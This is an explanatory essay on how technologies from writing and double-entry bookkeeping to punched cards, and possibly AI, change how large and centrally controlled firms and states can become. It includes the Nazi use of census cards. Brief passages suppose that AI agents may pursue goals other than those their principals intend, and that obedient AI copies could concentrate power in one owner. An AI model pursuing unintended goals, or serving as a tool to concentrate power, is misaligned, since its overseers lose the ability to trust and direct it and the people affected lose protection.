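# How AI could let companies and states grow larger and more centrally controlled

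## What limits the size of an organization

Companies, government departments and armies all have to coordinate the work of many people, and the effort this takes usually grows faster than the organization itself. That is one reason why no single firm runs the whole economy, and why the rulers of large territories have often known little about them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make individual tasks, such as checking invoices, cheaper. By letting a head office follow what a thousand branches are doing, it could also change how big an organization can become while a few people still direct it.

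Institutional scale is the number of people, sites, transactions or assets that one organization can run as a unit. Coordination cost is the time, money and error involved in making many people's work fit together. A scale-enabling capability slows the rise of coordination costs as the institution grows. By contrast, software that replaces a clerk lowers the cost of one task, whether the firm has ten people or ten thousand.

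An invented insurance company spends $60,000 a year on clerks at each branch office. The offices share a headquarters that costs $400,000 a year, regardless of how many offices there are. To reconcile its records and rules with the others, each office also spends $1,000 a year for every office in the company. The table gives the yearly cost per office, in thousands of dollars.

| Offices | At the start | Clerks at half the cost | Reconciling at a quarter of the cost |
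|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 80 | 102.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| 40 | 110 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 145 | 115 | 85 |

Cheaper clerks save $30,000 per office at every size, so the cheapest size remains 20 offices, whereas cheaper reconciling raises it to 40. A company with cheaper clerks might still grow by undercutting its rivals, but beyond 20 offices its cost per office would rise as before.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, draw the same line in a model of firms made up of people and AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools). They call skill at the work itself competence, and the ability to work well with others coordination. In their worked example, a firm of m workers with competence L and average coordination c has

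output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which comes quickly and then levels off. The last term is a drag that grows with size as long as c is below 1. Output per worker then peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1, which does not depend on L. The best size is 6 workers when c is 0.75 and between 16 and 17 when c is 0.9. When c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues concede that the formula is a little ad hoc. It illustrates how the two kinds of improvement have different effects on size, but it is not based on measurements of actual firms.

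### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

The modern discussion goes back to Coase (1937), who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why anyone works under a boss if prices can steer production. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Employment replaces that series of contracts with one, under which the worker agrees, for pay, to follow directions within certain limits.

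Coase argued that one big firm does not produce everything because organizing has costs too. As an entrepreneur takes on more transactions, each additional one may cost more to organize, and more resources end up in the wrong place. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm. He wrote that firms tend to be larger the lower their organizing costs are and, separately, "the slower these costs rise" with size. This second condition, which he identified in 1937, is the scale-enabling effect.

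Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms because they made it cheaper to organize over a distance. But he added in a note that most inventions also make markets cheaper to use, and that firms shrink if the cost of using markets falls more than the cost of organizing internally. The same caution applies to AI, so lower coordination costs do not by themselves imply bigger firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that the technology that automates supervision can also make it cheaper to coordinate through markets, and predicts that firm sizes will split according to how fast knowledge in a field goes out of date.

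Coase said less about why organizing gets harder with size. Later work suggests several reasons. Leaders may not know what is happening in their units, or may know but lack the time to act on it. Subordinates may not do what they are told. And even when each unit does its own job well, the units' work may not fit together.

### Orders, reports and layers

One manager can direct only so many people, a number known as the span of control, so a growing organization adds layers. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that these layers eventually limit its growth. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and assumed that losses compound from layer to layer. If every manager has a span of ten and there are five layers below the top, the lowest layer has 100,000 people. If each layer carries out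 90% of what the one above intends, the lowest carries out 0.9^5, or about 59%, of what the top intended.

By the same arithmetic, a technology that raised the fraction preserved at each layer from 90% to 98% would let about 90% of the intention survive five layers. If it instead let each manager supervise twenty people, four layers would be enough, and about 66% would survive with 90% preserved at each layer. But a manager with twenty subordinates has less time for each, so the fraction preserved at every layer may drop.

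Reports lose accuracy on the way up an organization, just as orders do on the way down. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's illustration, an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. An executive's limited time adds to the loss, because he can learn about new units only by giving up detail about the old ones. All this happens even when everyone wants the same thing. Often they do not, which adds the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a person who acts for you to pursue your aims when you cannot see everything he does.

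The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that layers of hierarchy need not limit an organization's size if employees cannot tell when they are being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument because they think it depends on unrealistic assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation. The dispute may matter more now because software that can read all of an employee's work comes close to meeting Calvo and Wellisz's condition. The practical limit on size has risen in any case. Canbäck's 2002 doctoral thesis reported that no American business at the time of the research had more than a million employees or more than ten levels, but Amazon now has about 1.5 million employees.

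Some expect AI to close the gap between order and execution altogether. Dean Ball, who went on to be the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's commands are distorted at each level they pass through, whereas millions of AI agents would obey in unison. This assumes that the agents will obey. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares training an AI to writing a contract, because neither can specify everything. A designer therefore cannot be sure which goal the finished system is pursuing. Williamson's fraction, the share of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's goals, applies to AI subordinates too, and it could be lower than it looks.

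### Problems that travel upward

Managers would run short of time even if their staff were perfectly obedient. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, treats hierarchy as a way of rationing expertise. Production workers learn to solve the easiest and most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who handle the harder and more exceptional cases. Nobody has to know everything, and the scarcest experts see only the problems that no one below them could solve.

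Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day, solves nine and passes one to an expert, who can answer twenty a day. She can support twenty workers. If the workers get an AI tool that solves half of the problems they used to pass up, she can support forty. She can also support forty if she gets the tool instead and it lets her answer forty questions a day. The firm doubles in size either way, but workers make a larger share of the decisions if they have the tool. If the expert has it, she makes the same share as before, for twice as many workers.

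*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) puts a limit on these gains. If some consequential decisions still need a person, and those decisions take up a fraction f of a manager's capacity for each subordinate, the manager's span of control cannot exceed 1/f subordinates, however good the AI becomes. If each subordinate takes up 2%, the limit is fifty. The limit disappears only if f falls to zero, which in practice means that managers let software make the consequential decisions too.

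### What a center can see

Even leaders with enough time need information about what they govern. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the anthropologist James C. Scott describes the premodern state as "partially blind", with little reliable knowledge of its subjects' wealth, landholdings, harvests or even identities. Officials gradually replaced local customs of naming, measuring and owning land with standard ones that the center could record and monitor. They were trying to increase what Scott calls legibility, the degree to which people and property appear in standard records that an administrator can read.

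Surnames are a good example, which Scott describes in an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In 1427 the Florentine state tried to list the names, ages, wealth and land of everyone it ruled. Most Tuscans had no family name. A third of households in the city declared a second name, a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were less common farther from the state's offices. The census failed, largely because people stalled. Without such records, an official depended on what Scott calls a "local tracker", someone who knew the place and could therefore mislead him.

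Standard records introduce their own errors. France long taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which tracked size reasonably well until peasants began building houses with fewer of them. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group AI models with market prices and government statistics because each compresses more detail than anyone could read into a summary that people can act on, and each leaves things out. One omission is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to state, such as a branch manager's sense of which customers will pay late. Economists have begun to model formally whether AI could bring this knowledge to headquarters.

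Subordinates also learn to distort the information they send to the center. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, senior Chinese officials have rewarded or sidelined provincial administrators based on figures such as economic growth, and the administrators responded by doctoring the figures. AI-written reports might not end this, because the officials under review can have their staff write the documents that the AI reads.

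The same essay objects to seeing bureaucracy as a machine for transmitting orders. It draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that explicit central coordination was only the small, visible part of all coordination, and that most of the rest came from people at every level adjusting to one another. Much of that adjustment settles conflicts that orders leave open. For example, the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and getting immediate help to the unemployed, and no instruction from above removed the conflict. Even if AI agents executed every order exactly, somebody would still have to make such choices. If the center insisted on making them all, its own capacity would become the bottleneck.

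AI agents have also been bad at adjusting to one another. Imas and colleagues cite benchmark results from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost context in handoffs or did not verify results properly. AI has improved quickly since then, but in October 2026 Imas and colleagues still judged current models fairly poor at coordinating.

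### Size and central control

An organization is centrally controlled when a few people at the center make, or can override, decisions throughout it. An organization can be large without being centrally controlled. Coase gives the example of a department store, where management can assign floor space to the sections or let them bid for it. The store is equally large either way. A franchise chain can have thousands of outlets whose owners hire and fire as they please. Even a restaurant with six employees can be centrally controlled, with an owner who approves every purchase and shift.

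Large institutions have often grown by delegating decision rights, the authority to decide a given matter, because the center could not handle every decision itself. Growth alone is therefore weak evidence of who is in charge. Control also depends on who can override decisions. If headquarters sees every branch decision as it happens and may reverse it, a company can be highly centralized even if its organization chart shows extensive delegation.

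People fear organizations that are both larger and more centrally controlled because ruling many people has always required the cooperation of many. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* observes that whoever runs a project that large has to persuade its staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can deliberately lose paperwork. An order to deport a village passes through the same layers of staff as an order to pave a road, and may be carried out just as imperfectly. This loss of control, which Williamson counted as inefficiency, has therefore also protected people, though unreliably. Better monitoring from the center would weaken that protection, and so would a staff made of copies of one AI, which the writer Wei Dai has argued could share a single owner's aims.

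The better-known argument about AI and power concerns the labor market. If AI does most of the work, income shifts to the owners of capital, and governments no longer depend on ordinary people for taxes, production or military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares such a government to a rentier state, which is not funded by its citizens' taxes and responds less to their needs. 80,000 Hours makes a similar case, but says that regulation, competition between AI companies or wide access to good models might keep power spread out.

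The argument from scale holds even if labor keeps its value. A company could keep every employee, and pay them well, while headquarters became able to see and overrule decisions that employees used to make. AI could also replace many workers and leave firms small. When Imas and colleagues raise the AI's task skills above those of every human in their example but hold its coordination at the human average, the best AI firm still has only about seven copies of the AI. One giant firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output if they instead keep the AI's task skills modest and raise its coordination past the threshold.

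## Writing, money and double-entry bookkeeping

A written message can pass through many hands without changing. *Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, 2022) retells Thucydides' account of an Athenian commander in Sicily who sent his report home as a letter because he did not trust messengers to repeat it accurately. Written records also outlast the memory of the people who made them, and money lets a treasury add up grain, cloth and labor in one unit. If the difficulty of coordinating people limited the size of early states, these inventions should have raised the limit.

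Larger societies usually have more layers of government, and by Williamson's reasoning each layer is another place where orders and reports can go wrong. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 1,121 traditional societies, each additional level of political authority was associated with about four times the population. However, the population sizes of societies with different numbers of levels overlapped considerably, and some large populations had few levels.

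### Turning points in the growth of states

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for limits on growth using Seshat, a database of past societies ranging from villages to empires. They used 414 data points, typically a century apart, from 285 polities (political units of any size) in 30 regions. Each data point has nine measures of complexity. Four mainly describe scale: population, territory, the capital's population and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

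Following an earlier analysis by the Seshat team, Shin and colleagues condensed the nine measures with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of measures that varies most across the cases, then further combinations that are uncorrelated with it. The first combination accounts for 77.2% of the variation and weights all nine measures similarly, so it works as an overall score for how large and elaborate a polity was. The second accounts for 6.0%. Writing, money and texts raise this "records score", while population, territory and capital size lower it, so a polity scores high if its record-keeping is advanced for its size.

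Among the smallest polities, the average records score falls as the overall score rises, because size grows faster than record-keeping. The records score starts to rise at an overall score of about −2.5, as writing and money catch up, and falls again from about −0.5, as size once more grows faster. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. They suggest that polities with poor records have trouble growing much beyond the Scale Threshold, and that those past the Information Threshold have records good enough to support further expansion.

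Iceland was near the Scale Threshold around AD 1000, and Latium, the region around Rome, was near the Information Threshold in 700 BC. Kohler and colleagues give a median population of 22,750 for example polities near the Scale Threshold and 87,000 for those near the Information Threshold. The averages are much higher, about 48,000 and 300,000, so neither threshold corresponds to a specific number of people.

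In Japan's Kansai region, the state adopted written administration as it grew. Its overall score was −0.57 around AD 400, 0.20 a century later and 1.64 by AD 600. By then it had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and fiscal system, and a formal law code. Its elite had also been preparing to register commoners and control them directly. The dominant clan's territory expanded significantly during the fifth and sixth centuries, and Shin and colleagues presume that better administration helped. But the treasury and the law code seem to have come late in that expansion, so they may have been a response to it.

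### Did writing cause the growth?

The theory is based on a component that explains only 6.0% of the variation, but a small component can still hold a real pattern. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a sine wave, where the same method assigns 98% of the variation to a straight line and only 2% to the remainder, even though the remainder contains the whole wave.

A bigger problem is that Shin and colleagues based their main results on inspecting graphs by eye. Each point on the curve averages the records scores of different polities, so the curve does not show that any particular state stalled until it learned to write. They also traced each region separately, and nearly all Old World regions improved their records score in the middle range, so it is unlikely that a few odd cases produced the pattern. Even so, Kohler and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, call the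 model tentative and the analysis somewhat crude.

The pattern also doesn't show whether writing or growth came first. Writing needs scribes, and eventually schools and archives, so a polity may have to be large before it is worth supporting them. Writing may also help polities grow. Kohler and colleagues propose testing whether poor records hold polities back by checking if growth slows before each major advance in record-keeping and speeds up just after it. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody had tried this. It would be difficult with data points a century apart.

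A third factor could also have driven both. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes on Seshat data and found the strongest support for agricultural productivity and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. A state that conquers its neighbors has more people to tax and more reason to keep lists of them. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity covered by *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* also use Seshat, so most of this literature relies on the same database.

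*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) places societies on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate the order in which taxes, writing and states appeared. In its sample, 21 of 27 states had writing, compared with 16 of 147 societies without a state. In the paper's model, societies with writing become states at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for those without it. But states also adopt writing at a rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for non-states, so each seems to make the other more likely.

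In the same model, writing appears only in societies that already collect taxes, which fits the view that officials first wanted writing to record what people owed. This result is less secure because it rests on only 83 societies. Five of the 53 societies without taxes had writing, and the model can account for them only if they once had taxes and gave them up. Opie and Atkinson also caution that their method does not explicitly model how societies adopt practices from their neighbors.

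The polities of the Americas fit the thresholds less well. They come from six of the 30 regions, and most never crossed the Scale Threshold. Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, came close around AD 1200 with an overall score of −2.57. Only Cuzco, under the Inca, crossed the Information Threshold. It reached an overall score of 0.02 by 1500, but its records score was −2.26, far below the average for polities with similar overall scores.

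The Inca had no currency and no script that represented speech. They kept records on khipu, sets of knotted cords. Kohler and colleagues report the archaeologist Steven Wernke's argument that Seshat undervalues khipu because its coding assumes that writing represents sounds. If he is right, the Inca may not be an exception. But a theory becomes hard to refute if researchers rescore each case that contradicts it.

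Size and writing were also poorly matched in other American societies. Maya polities were small but had elaborate writing. Across 30 pre-modern cases in Mesoamerica, Gary Feinman and David Carballo found only a weak correlation between size and the development of writing, and they argue that whether rulers governed autocratically or collectively mattered just as much as size. The network around Chaco Canyon, in what is now the southwestern United States, covered some 160,000 square kilometers without any writing, though its leaders built roads and what appear to have been signaling stations on high ground. Shin and colleagues suggest that societies developed writing once they grew large enough to need it, and that most American societies stayed too small because they lacked animals that could carry riders or heavy loads.

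Writing also affected who held power within a state. The earliest scripts of Egypt, Mesopotamia and China were so cumbersome that few people learned them, which guaranteed the literate a privileged position. Alphabets were easier to learn, and the anthropologist Jack Goody thought widespread literacy was one of the foundations of Greek democracy. So writing, which let states grow, could concentrate control in a small class of scribes or give many citizens the means to check their rulers.

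### How double entry works

Bankers in northern Italy were using an early form of double-entry bookkeeping by the early thirteenth century, and the friar Luca Pacioli published the first printed description in 1494. The economist Basil Yamey, in *Pacioli's De Scripturis* (2004), complained that Pacioli had left out a worked set of account books, the thing a learner most needs.

The bookkeeper enters each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. Roughly, a debit shows value coming into an account and a credit shows value going out. A debit in a person's account means he owes the business money. The capital account shows what the business owes its owner.

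Imagine a merchant in Venice who has 1,000 ducats and sends cloth to an agent in Alexandria.

| Event | Debit | Credit | Ducats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merchant puts in her money | Cash | Capital | 1,000 |
| She buys cloth | Voyage | Cash | 600 |
| She pays the freight | Voyage | Cash | 40 |
| The agent sells the cloth | Agent | Voyage | 900 |
| The agent charges a commission | Voyage | Agent | 30 |
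| The agent sends money home | Cash | Agent | 800 |

The bookkeeper then adds up the accounts to get a trial balance.

| Account | Debits | Credits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1,800 | 640 | 1,160 debit |
| Voyage | 670 | 900 | 230 credit |
| Agent | 900 | 830 | 70 debit |
| Capital | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 credit |
| Total | 3,370 | 3,370 | |

The voyage made a profit of 230 ducats. Adding this to the capital account brings it to 1,230, which equals the 1,160 ducats in cash plus the 70 that the agent still owes. The books thus measure profit independently of capital and then link the two, which Ryan (2014) describes in *Did double-entry bookkeeping contribute to economic development* as the substance of the method.

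Suppose the bookkeeper records the freight correctly in the cash account but writes 4 instead of 40 in the voyage account. Total debits fall to 3,334 while credits stay at 3,370, and he can see from the gap of 36 that something is wrong. If he forgot the freight altogether or charged it to a different voyage, the totals would still match and he would have no such warning.

Fraud can also leave the totals equal. If the agent sells the cloth for 1,000 ducats, reports 900 and keeps the rest, the bookkeeper enters 900 on both sides and the books balance. A trial balance compares entries only with one another, so the merchant needs another source to learn what cloth sold for in Alexandria.

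### What an absent owner can see

Even so, the books are useful to an owner who never leaves Venice. The voyage account shows what one venture earned, so she can compare it with a voyage to Constantinople. The agent's account records that he owes her 70 ducats, so he cannot quietly forget the debt. If all her agents report under the same headings, she can also compare their reports and may catch the fraud that the trial balance missed. For example, she would have reason to question an agent who reported 900 ducats for his cloth if another in the same port got 1,000 for the same quality that month.

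Standard accounts also reduce how much an owner has to read. Suppose a branch fills 300 pages of ledger a year and its closing balances take up three. An owner with time for 60 pages could read a fifth of one branch's entries, or the balances of 20 branches. Balances therefore increase a center's processing capacity, the number of units whose affairs it can take in and act on in one round of decisions. Each new branch still needs a bookkeeper, but it adds only three pages to the owner's reading. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps a company's records in one shared system, extends this approach.

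The other 297 pages contain things the partner might want to know. A poor result could mean that the branch manager is stealing or that a ship sank. A loan looks the same in the balance whether the borrower is about to repay it or doesn't intend to.

### Did double entry make large firms possible?

In the early twentieth century, the German economist Werner Sombart argued that double entry had been essential to the rise of capitalism because it reduced a business to quantities. *The Dutch East-India Company and accounting for social capital* (Robertson and Funnell, 2012) summarizes his view that capitalists who continually reinvested their profits depended on books that measured the return. The philosopher Oswald Spengler, who quoted Sombart, ranked the inventor of double entry with Columbus and Copernicus.

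Yamey spent decades arguing against this, and Ryan reviews his case. If merchants used their books to make decisions based on profit, they should have balanced them regularly. Yet a writer on bookkeeping in 1651 listed only three occasions for doing so: when the ledger was full, when the merchant stopped trading and when he died. Yamey also examined seven actual sets of books kept between 1655 and 1774. Three of the owners balanced their books every year, three did so irregularly and one never did in 11 years. Four sets left out some assets or debts, and the totals in three did not balance.

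These books were the ones Yamey could get hold of, not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common such habits were. But their owners had all adopted double entry, and most were evidently not using it to track their return on capital. Yamey added that a merchant cannot tell from his total profit which goods to buy next, and that single-entry records could have supplied whatever information he did use. He thought most merchants knew their own affairs too well to need elaborate calculations.

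This last argument is weaker for a business with distant branches, whose owner cannot know every transaction personally. Frederic Lane, a historian of medieval Venice, argued that double entry helped merchants who worked from a desk deal with the principal-agent problem. Yamey denied that it could have. Picciaia and colleagues present newly discovered evidence for Lane's view, and say that Yamey was unwilling to consider the evidence Lane had produced. Lane could be right even if Sombart was wrong, because account books that are useless for choosing investments may still show what an agent owes.

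The records of two Italian businesses fit a modest version of Lane's argument. Francesco Datini, a merchant of Prato who died in 1410, had companies in Italy, Avignon and Spain. He left hundreds of account books, the later ones in double entry, and about 150,000 letters. The letters suggest that he could not learn enough about what his partners were doing from ledgers alone. The Medici bank's branches were separate partnerships that sent their balances to Florence each year so that the senior partners could look for doubtful debts. The London and Bruges branches lent heavily to rulers who did not repay. The senior partners had the reports but did not stop the lending in time, and the bank collapsed in 1494.

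The Dutch East India Company became far larger than either business without adopting double entry throughout. Dutch merchants in the early seventeenth century knew the method better than anyone else in Europe, but Robertson and Funnell found that the company's domestic operations never used it across all of its chambers, or regional offices. Investors could not calculate the return on their money, and neither expected nor asked to.

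Robertson's (2011) *Capitalism and accounting in the Dutch East-India Company 1602-1623* describes the company's books as a hybrid, based on the accounts that northern European agents kept. The books were meant to promote good stewardship and ensure that the towns involved got a fair share of the business. The company never published accounts in almost two hundred years.

This is strong evidence that a firm could grow very large without full double entry. It is weaker evidence about centralized control, because the chambers and their towns divided the business between them, and a single head office might have needed more comparable books. The company's accounting system may also have contributed to its collapse. Yaemori argues in *Netherlands East India Company's accounting practices and its management* that it was the main cause, because it left managers ignorant of the company's condition.

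China is a less clear-cut example. According to *Reframing imperial China's indigenous accounting history*, some Chinese enterprises kept their own accounting methods into the early twentieth century while adopting Western technology. But those methods may have done much the same job as European double entry. Lowenstein and Cao, in *Business Accounting at Fengshengtai in Late Imperial China*, found that a salt trader from Shanxi recorded every transaction in two separate accounts, and they argue that Shanxi merchants may well have developed their own form of double entry. As with the khipu, historians looking for the European technique can miss a local equivalent.

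Early factories grew without much help from double entry either. Ryan cites research that accountants worked out how to record a firm's internal industrial activity in double entry only in about 1875. Before then, many factory owners were content if they could pay wages and meet their debts, and selling prices were so far above costs that they could get by with inaccurate accounts.

Today all but the smallest profit-seeking firms use double entry, but Basu and Waymire (2020), in *The Evolution of Double-Entry Bookkeeping*, stress how slowly it displaced single entry. They consider three explanations for its success. Managers may have judged it better, it may have made little difference and become a custom, or firms using it may have been more likely to survive, even though nobody fully understood why. They pursue the third. If it is correct, double entry could have helped firms last even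 if Yamey is right that merchants rarely consulted their profit figures.

Governments also tried double-entry bookkeeping. When Louis XIV died in 1715, the French crown was close to bankruptcy, and its tax collectors profited by holding on to money they had collected. The accounting historian Yannick Lemarchand describes how the new government, advised by the financiers known as the Pâris brothers, made collectors keep daily journals and send copies to Paris for entry in double-entry ledgers. Officials could then see how much cash each collector was holding, which gave Paris more control over them. But the system depended on political support, and the government dropped it in 1726, when the brothers fell from favor.

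## Punched cards in companies, welfare offices and persecution

Clerks in Paris could copy the tax collectors' journals into one set of ledgers because the crown had far fewer tax collectors than subjects. But a census covers everyone, and for most of the nineteenth century clerks tallied the answers by hand. The United States took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, according to The Henry Ford's *Hollerith Tabulating Machine, 1890*. The government then held a contest for a faster method, and Herman Hollerith, a former census employee, won it with an electrical machine that counted punched cards.

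### How a person became a card

Census takers still went from house to house and wrote the answers on paper. A clerk at the office then punched one card for each person. Each position on the card stood for one possible answer, so a hole in one place meant the person was a woman and a hole in another meant she came from Germany.

An operator then put the card in a press and lowered a plate of pins onto it. Wherever there was a hole, a pin went through into a well of mercury and completed an electrical circuit, which moved a dial forward by one. A circuit could also open the lid of one compartment in a sorting box, where the operator then dropped the card. At the end of a run, the dials showed the totals and the cards were in separate piles that could be counted again.

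Sorting punched cards made it easier to count people by combinations of answers. Suppose a city's cards record two sexes, five age groups, ten occupations and four birthplaces, which makes 400 possible combinations. A clerk working by hand would need a tally sheet with 400 boxes, or would have to reread all the original forms for each new question. With cards, the office could pull out the women, then the tailors among them, then the tailors from Germany, with fewer cards to sort each time. Once the cards were punched, an extra table of occupation by birthplace took only as long as running them through the machine, so officials no longer had to decide in advance which combinations they wanted.

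The 1890 census counted 62,622,250 people. The forms began to arrive in September, and The Franklin Institute's *Case Files* dates the end of the population count to December 12, about 20 months sooner than the office could have finished by hand. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) notes that other estimates of the time saved run from six weeks to three years. The general count was still unfinished in August 1891, but by that December the office had published ten times as much information as at the same point a decade earlier.

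WETA also reports that processing costs fell by $5 million. The saving must be relative to what the same tables would have cost by hand, not to the 1880 census, which cost only about $5.8 million in total. The 1890 census cost about $11.5 million, or 18 cents a person, up from 12 cents in 1880. Hollerith's machine made each count cheaper, and the government responded by ordering many more.

### From statistics to accounts

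Hollerith also looked for customers who would need his machines between censuses. In the mid-1890s the New York Central Railroad began using them to process its freight waybills, the documents that travel with each shipment. Clerks punched the details of each waybill onto cards, which the head office could sort by station or type of freight. Lars Heide's history *Punched-Card Systems and the Early Information Explosion* (2009) traces the use of the machines from this kind of work to the national registers of the 1930s and 1940s.

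Life insurers first used punched cards for statistics, such as death rates by age and occupation, and later for individual policyholders' bills and accounts (JoAnne Yates, *Structuring the Information Age*, 2005). Statistics could be read off a dial, but each bill had to show the policyholder's name and premium, so insurers pressed the manufacturers for machines that could print. The largest insurers already had millions of small policies before they adopted the cards, so the cards did not make large insurers possible, though they may have made further growth cheaper.

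### A wage record for every worker

The Social Security Act of 1935 promised American workers pensions based on their past wages, so the government needed a record of what each worker had earned from every employer over decades. Its planners briefly considered filing the records by name. *Fifty Years of Operations in the Social Security Administration* (Cronin, 1985) recounts that they then looked in the Washington phone book and found 33 John Smiths and 18 Mary Joneses.

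Names identify people less reliably as a file grows. A city office can tell a few dozen John Smiths apart by their birthdays, but a national office has thousands of them, and a wage report for John Smith could belong to any one. If the file doubles in size, so does the number of people the average worker might be confused with. A unique number identifies one person however large the file is. The nine-digit Social Security number therefore helped the government keep records on a national scale, and would have done so even if clerks had stored them in filing cabinets.

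The Social Security Board had no local offices yet, so it turned to the Post Office, which had about 45,000. Post offices began contacting employers in mid-November 1936, and more than 22 million completed applications came back within a month of the forms going out. The Board had expected to register 26 million workers at first. By the end of June 1937 it had issued about 30 million Social Security numbers. No building in Washington had floors strong enough to hold the paper records, according to the Social Security Administration's *Research Note #6*, so they went to an old Coca-Cola factory in Baltimore.

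IBM's *The birth of Social Security* says that IBM, the successor to Hollerith's company, won the contract because no other company could do the job. According to Cronin, however, Burroughs and Monroe submitted detailed plans for manual bookkeeping, and the operating costs of their plans and IBM's were so close that the Board stopped considering cost. It chose IBM because it expected a mechanized system to adapt better to new procedures and a growing workload. The planners thus believed that clerks could have kept 26 million accounts without punched cards, although nobody tested this.

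The office in Baltimore kept eight files on the workers. Five were ordered by number and one by name. The other two used a phonetic code, so that a clerk could find a worker whose employers spelled his name differently. One of these two, the visible index, consisted of more than 27 million bamboo strips covered in laminated paper.

Each worker also had a summary card showing his earnings to date. When an employer reported wages, clerks punched a card for each employee. A collator, which merges two ordered decks, then placed these cards with the matching summary cards. Once a year the tabulating machines read the merged deck, added the new wages to the old totals and punched new summary cards.

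Sorting machines of this kind read one digit at a time, so they needed nine passes to put cards in order by a nine-digit number. Each card therefore took the same work to sort in a file of thirty million as in a file of a thousand. The total workload was still large. Posting wages took about 18 operations, and the agency had 578 accounting machines by 1941 and more than 800 by 1956. But the basic method lasted almost twenty years, until computers replaced it.

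The file gave one office records on tens of millions of workers, but that office had little power over them beyond calculating their pensions. The public was still wary. The Board considered giving each worker a metal plate with his name and number, but dropped the idea after newspapers printed pictures of metal disks on chains. It rejected fingerprints because people associated them with criminals.

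Cronin writes that the Social Security number originally existed only to record wages. The tax authorities adopted it in 1962 and the Defense Department in 1967, because a number that identifies each worker is useful to any agency with records on the same people. Today the number also makes it much easier for governments to join their files.

### The German censuses

Germany's 1933 census asked about religion, as German censuses had long done, and IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, processed the answers on Hollerith cards. In 1939 the Nazi government asked about ancestry instead. Every household had to fill in a supplementary card saying whether its members had Jewish grandparents.

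Zimmermann's essay for the German Federal Archives, *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*, describes how officials tried to get accurate answers on the census cards about ancestry and education. They threatened heavy penalties for false answers, let households return the card in a sealed envelope, and promised that census takers would keep the answers secret and that the government would use them only for statistics. The census counted 318,320 people with at least one Jewish grandparent.

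The cards carried names and addresses. They reached police registration offices in April and May 1941, and in 1942 they went to the Reich Kinship Office, which certified people's ancestry. Historians disagree about whether anyone used them to organize deportations. In *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, Friedländer (2001) thought that lists made with Hollerith machines were probably the basis for the deportations from Germany. Jewish Virtual Library's *Hollerith Machine* also calls a register based on the 1939 census one of the sources for the deportation lists.

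Zimmermann answers that nobody has proved this, and that it is rather unlikely because the cards arrived so late. Systematic deportations from Germany began in October 1941, so his argument is more convincing for the Kinship Office than for the police, who had the cards about five months earlier. But the police had many other records. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, the Germans and their collaborators used the membership lists of Jewish communities, parish records of converts, tax records and police registries. Neighbors pointed out where Jews lived, and some people took money to denounce those in hiding.

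Clerks compiled at least one large national file by hand, without Hollerith cards. *Technology and Representation II* (Ginsburg, 2006) quotes the historian Michael Allen on this file, the Volkstumskartei, which was the security police's card file of non-German inhabitants. Officials cross-checked it against police files of Jewish identity cards and attached black tabs to the cards of Jews.

### The dispute over IBM

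In his 2001 book *IBM and the Holocaust*, the journalist Edwin Black called IBM's technology "indispensable" to the Holocaust, but also said that the Holocaust would have happened without it. Critics asked how both could be true. In an article with the same title, Black (2021) argues that without IBM the Nazis would still have killed hundreds of thousands of Jews, but that IBM helped them to kill six million.

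Where the victims lived is strong evidence against this claim about scale. The Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that about 4.5 million of them lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union. Many lived in mostly Jewish communities that the Germans could easily find, in regions where the museum doubts there were machines even for tabulating a census. Friedländer writes that in most of eastern Europe the Germans simply ordered Jews to report to a certain place at a certain time. If so, the Nazis could have found millions of their victims without punched cards.

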